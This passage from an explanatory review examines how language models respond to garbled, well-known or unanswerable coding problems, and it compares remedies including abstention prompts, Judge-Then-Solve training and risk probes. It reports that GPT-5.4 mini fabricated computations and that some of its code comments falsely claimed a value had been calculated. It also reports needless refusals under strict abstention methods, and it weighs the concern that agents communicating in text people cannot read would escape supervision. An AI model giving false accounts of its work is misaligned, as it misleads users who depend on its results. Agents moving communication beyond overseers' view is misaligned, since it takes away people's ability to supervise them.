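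Adikari and Herath attribute the matches to recall, because people have discussed the early problems online for about two decades. They are probably right about many of the matches. But the early problems are also easier, and a model could work out some of the answers without writing code, so the difference between 44.3 and 0.1 percent reflects how hard the problems are as well as how well known they are.

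GPT-5.4 mini produced the most elaborate invention. In one set-up, it wrote a routine that multiplied the problem's number by 97, added 13 and scrambled the result, without using the problem's text. It applied this routine to 792 problems and got none right. Of all the methods that computed nothing, 2,549 contained no hint of this, and 18 had comments stating that the program had calculated the value.

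The instructions encouraged some of this, because they required a method for every problem and gave the models no way to report failure. Adikari and Herath acknowledge that the models might have behaved very differently if the prompt had allowed them to do so. They also left out eight problem files to see what the models would do, but didn't ask the models to report missing files, so a model that skipped one might have noticed it was missing or might never have looked for it.

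### Unreadable text and human control

Sendyka and colleagues see two risks for software. First, a pull towards familiar problems can make a model behave in unpredictable and opaque ways, which is dangerous in critical systems. Second, if agents that work together by exchanging messages can act on text that people can't read, people may lose the ability to supervise them. The researchers compare this to an episode in which two Facebook agents began communicating in a language of their own. They connect it with "intellectual debt", the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term for relying on something without knowing how it works.

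Their experiment gives some support to the first concern. A user who trusted the models' code for the two-medians task would have got wrong results. However, the mistake was fairly predictable, since all five models made it. Someone who knows the famous exercises could anticipate and test for it. The danger is greater for users who don't know that their request resembles a famous exercise.

The experiment provides much less evidence for the second concern. It involved no agents, and the researchers garbled the text themselves. The models replied in ordinary Python that any programmer could inspect. They also solved no new exercises above a noise rate of 0.7, so text that badly damaged could do little more than identify a well-known task. Agents usually need to tell each other new things, such as which file to change or what a test returned. Some new information can get through at lower noise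 rates, but a supervisor could ask another model to translate the message. A private code that agents developed themselves would be harder to deal with, but the experiment didn't test whether they would develop one.

A more ordinary accident seems more likely, in which a tool cuts a message short, the next agent fills in the usual ending and acts on it, and the log records the task as successful. A person could read every message, but none would show that the agent had guessed.

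### Remedies

The cheapest remedy is an instruction. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's request) describing when a model should not answer. It increased abstention without many more needless refusals. Gu and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to check for missing information first, and compared it with two kinds of training. One was the reinforcement learning described above. In the other, called Judge-Then-Solve, the model had to declare each question answerable or unanswerable before doing anything else, and stop if it was unanswerable. The results are percentages:

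| Method | DeepSeek: abstained on unanswerable questions | DeepSeek: correct on answerable questions | Qwen: abstained on unanswerable questions | Qwen: correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6 | 91.8 | 21.1 | 97.5 |
| Instruction to check first | 52.7 | 89.1 | 65.8 | 94.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 52.7 | 90.3 | 63.6 | 96.1 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5 | 86.8 | 72.4 | 93.4 |

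The instruction did about as well as reinforcement learning on abstention, though it lowered accuracy slightly more. Judge-Then-Solve did best, but the DeepSeek model then declined 7.6 percent of the answerable questions, compared with 0.4 percent under the instruction. If 50 of 1,000 requests were unanswerable, the model would catch about 44 of them under Judge-Then-Solve and needlessly decline 72 others. Under the instruction, it would catch about 26 and needlessly decline four. The stricter method may be worth using for medical advice, but most programmers would probably switch it off.

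Tsvilodub and colleagues instead rewarded models for stopping soon after they mentioned missing information. This raised abstention by about 15 to 18 percentage points, lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 3 points and shortened reasoning by 44 percent. Rewarding correct behaviour alone also improved abstention, so part of the gain probably came from training on unanswerable questions.

These studies count a request for clarification as one form of abstention, so their scores don't show whether a model asked a useful question. In the backup example, a model that asks "How many days?" identifies the missing number, while one that replies "Your request is unclear" leaves the user to find it.

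Restating the problem before solving it has a mixed record. In the experiment with invisible characters, Qwen3-30B did well only when its cleaned-up version preserved the meaning. Yan and colleagues warn that a summary can drop the detail that makes a problem unusual. A model that restates the two-medians task as "find the median of two sorted arrays" has already got the task wrong. The restatement is more useful if users see it, because they can correct it before the model writes code. None of these studies tested showing users the restatement of a garbled problem.

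A system could also flag risky inputs before the model answers. Garg and Beck trained a probe to predict failure from the model's first layer. Flagging the 10 percent of prompts that the probe rated riskiest caught only 16 to 33 percent of the failures, depending on the model, and 58 to 77 percent of the flagged prompts did fail. This is much better than flagging at random, but it requires access to the model's hidden states. The probe also might not flag a garbled version of a famous exercise, because the model may well get that right. A check for words that aren't in a dictionary might work better for catching both silent guesses and errors on strings like `k$rJQH`, but it would miss "older than days" because each word is in the dictionary.
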